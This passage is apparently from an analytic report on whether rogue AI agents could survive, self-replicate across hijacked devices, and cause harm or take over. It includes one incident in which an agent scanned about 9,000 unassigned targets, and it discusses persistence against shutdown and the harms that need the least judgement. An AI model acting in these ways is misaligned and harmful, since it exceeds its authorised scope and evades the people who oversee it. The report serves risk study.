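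An agent can also avoid hard choices by picking easy targets. In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, an agent that could not reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others, according to *Anthropic's Claude hacked three real-life companies during security capabilities test* (Tom's Hardware). Similarly, a human criminal whom Anthropic described in August 2025 chose victims largely by scanning the internet for devices that looked vulnerable. The criminal used Claude to steal data and extort money from organisations in several sectors.

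Picking easy targets works only if the attacker doesn't care much who the victim is. A thief can rob whichever company left its systems open, but a spy who wants one government's plans has to get into that government's systems. It is well established that attackers can find many weak targets, but it is still conjecture that an agent could combine small successes against them into a catastrophe.

The best-documented substitute for an agent's judgement is human judgement. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers six months in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude in cyber operations. It describes Claude's role as having moved "from assistant to orchestrator", but people still decided what the operations were for. RAND found that agents put such attacks within reach of novices, which suggests that the people directing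 them may not need much technical skill, though a novice may also be a poor strategist.

An agent that follows a criminal's strategy poses a different kind of danger from one that acts on its own strategy, because it is a tool and arresting the criminal may end the operation. The harm to victims is the same, but such a case provides little evidence about whether the agent could have carried out the operation alone.

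A small model could also rely on a larger model's judgement, but it would need some judgement of its own to recognise when to ask for help and what to ask. In Anthropic's replication experiments, the smaller open-weight models could ask a larger model for help but didn't manage to make meaningful use of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. None of them completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed the work.

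### Surviving and doing harm

An agent that avoids removal doesn't necessarily do much damage. For example, Anthropic estimates, according to Centrum.cz, that the 133,000 copies in a botnet the size of Kimwolf would share the computing power of at most about 40 H100 processors.

Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), and Anthropic used 15 television boxes to run one copy. At that ratio, two million devices would run about 133,000 copies. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the whole network would produce about 52,000 tokens a second.

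But each copy would be extremely slow. AISI allowed its agents up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the 32-step attack, and one copy would take eight years to write that many. Many of those tokens were probably text that the agents read, which takes models less time than writing. But a copy would still take a month to write one million tokens. Adding copies wouldn't speed up a single attack much, because many steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

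The same network would be much better at work that splits into small, separate pieces. If one copy needs 17 minutes to write a 300-word message, 133,000 copies could write about 11 million a day, as long as the devices stayed on. So a network too slow to plan an attack might still run fraud on a very large scale. It could also do harm that barely uses the model. Kimwolf, for example, used its devices' internet connections to knock websites offline without a language model.

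The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the possibility that within a year AI could hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". In a more detailed scenario that Anthropic published the following month, agents break into data centres to speed up their growth. That step would remove the shortage of computing power, but Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate it, and data-centre owners monitor their processors more closely than most people monitor their television boxes.

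Rogue agents might be unable to take control of anything important even if nobody could fully remove them. Some people who argue that such agents would be hard to shut down don't claim that they could take over. They expect companies and governments to keep most of the world's processors and to guard new ones with increasing care. The agents would then fall further behind rivals that could run many more copies of equally good models, and the agents would become easier to find as they did more work. To take over, they would need significant new abilities, far more computing power, or positions that people had already given them, for example in the armed forces.

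This argument depends on who holds the processors, so it would weaken if agents could rent large numbers of them without identity checks. It also applies only to agents outside a developer's control. An agent inside an AI company may already have access to valuable systems, and it could do damage there without copying itself or paying for its own computing. Surviving outside a developer's control is therefore not enough for serious harm, and it is not always necessary.

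### Which harms need judgement?

Causing harm generally takes more judgement if the attacker needs a particular victim or has to stay hidden for a long time. The ratings below are this report's own and are for an agent working without human help.

| Harm | Judgement needed | What the agent would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Knocking websites offline with hijacked devices | Very little | Which websites to attack |
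| Destroying data with a worm | Little once the worm is spreading | When to release it |
| Stealing cryptocurrency | Little for each theft | Whether to act now or wait for a larger sum |
| Stealing data and demanding a ransom | Some | Which data the victim would pay for, and how much to ask |
| Spying on a chosen organisation | A lot | Which information matters, and what would alert the defenders |
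| Growing for months against a determined response | A lot | When to spread and when to stay quiet |
| Taking control of a country or its armed forces | Probably the most | How many people and institutions would react |

Destroying data is the most worrying of the harms near the top. A worm that wipes machines doesn't need to earn money or choose its victims carefully, and it can do its damage before anyone removes it. But whoever releases it needs a way into many machines. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the shortage of "elite exploits" as the main obstacle. These exploits work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without any action by the user.

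In 2025, GovAI combined its own risk model with a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. It concluded that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, data-damaging worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. This forecast depends on a big assumption, and the survey took place before anyone could use Claude Mythos. But METR lists finding security flaws among the tasks that take little effort to verify. The main obstacle to this harm is therefore in an area where agents are already strong, and their poor judgement does little to prevent it.

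Theft is similar on a smaller scale. A badly timed theft still costs the victim money, even if the agent gains too little to sustain itself.

Agents' poor judgement protects better against espionage and long-term growth, because a single careless action can expose months of work. The evidence is reasonably consistent. METR found agents weak at stealth, the agents in Liu and colleagues' tests kept setting off traps, and the hackers of 2025 still stepped in themselves at the critical stages. But only the last case involved real victims, and it shows that people can supply much of the judgement agents lack. No test comes close to a takeover, so there is no comparable evidence about it in either direction.

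An attacker that doesn't mind being caught needs less judgement for almost everything in the table, because most of the difficult choices are about what to do next without attracting attention. METR found limits on agents' ability to hide and withstand a shutdown, but these would do little to stop an agent, or a person directing one, that only wanted to cause damage once.
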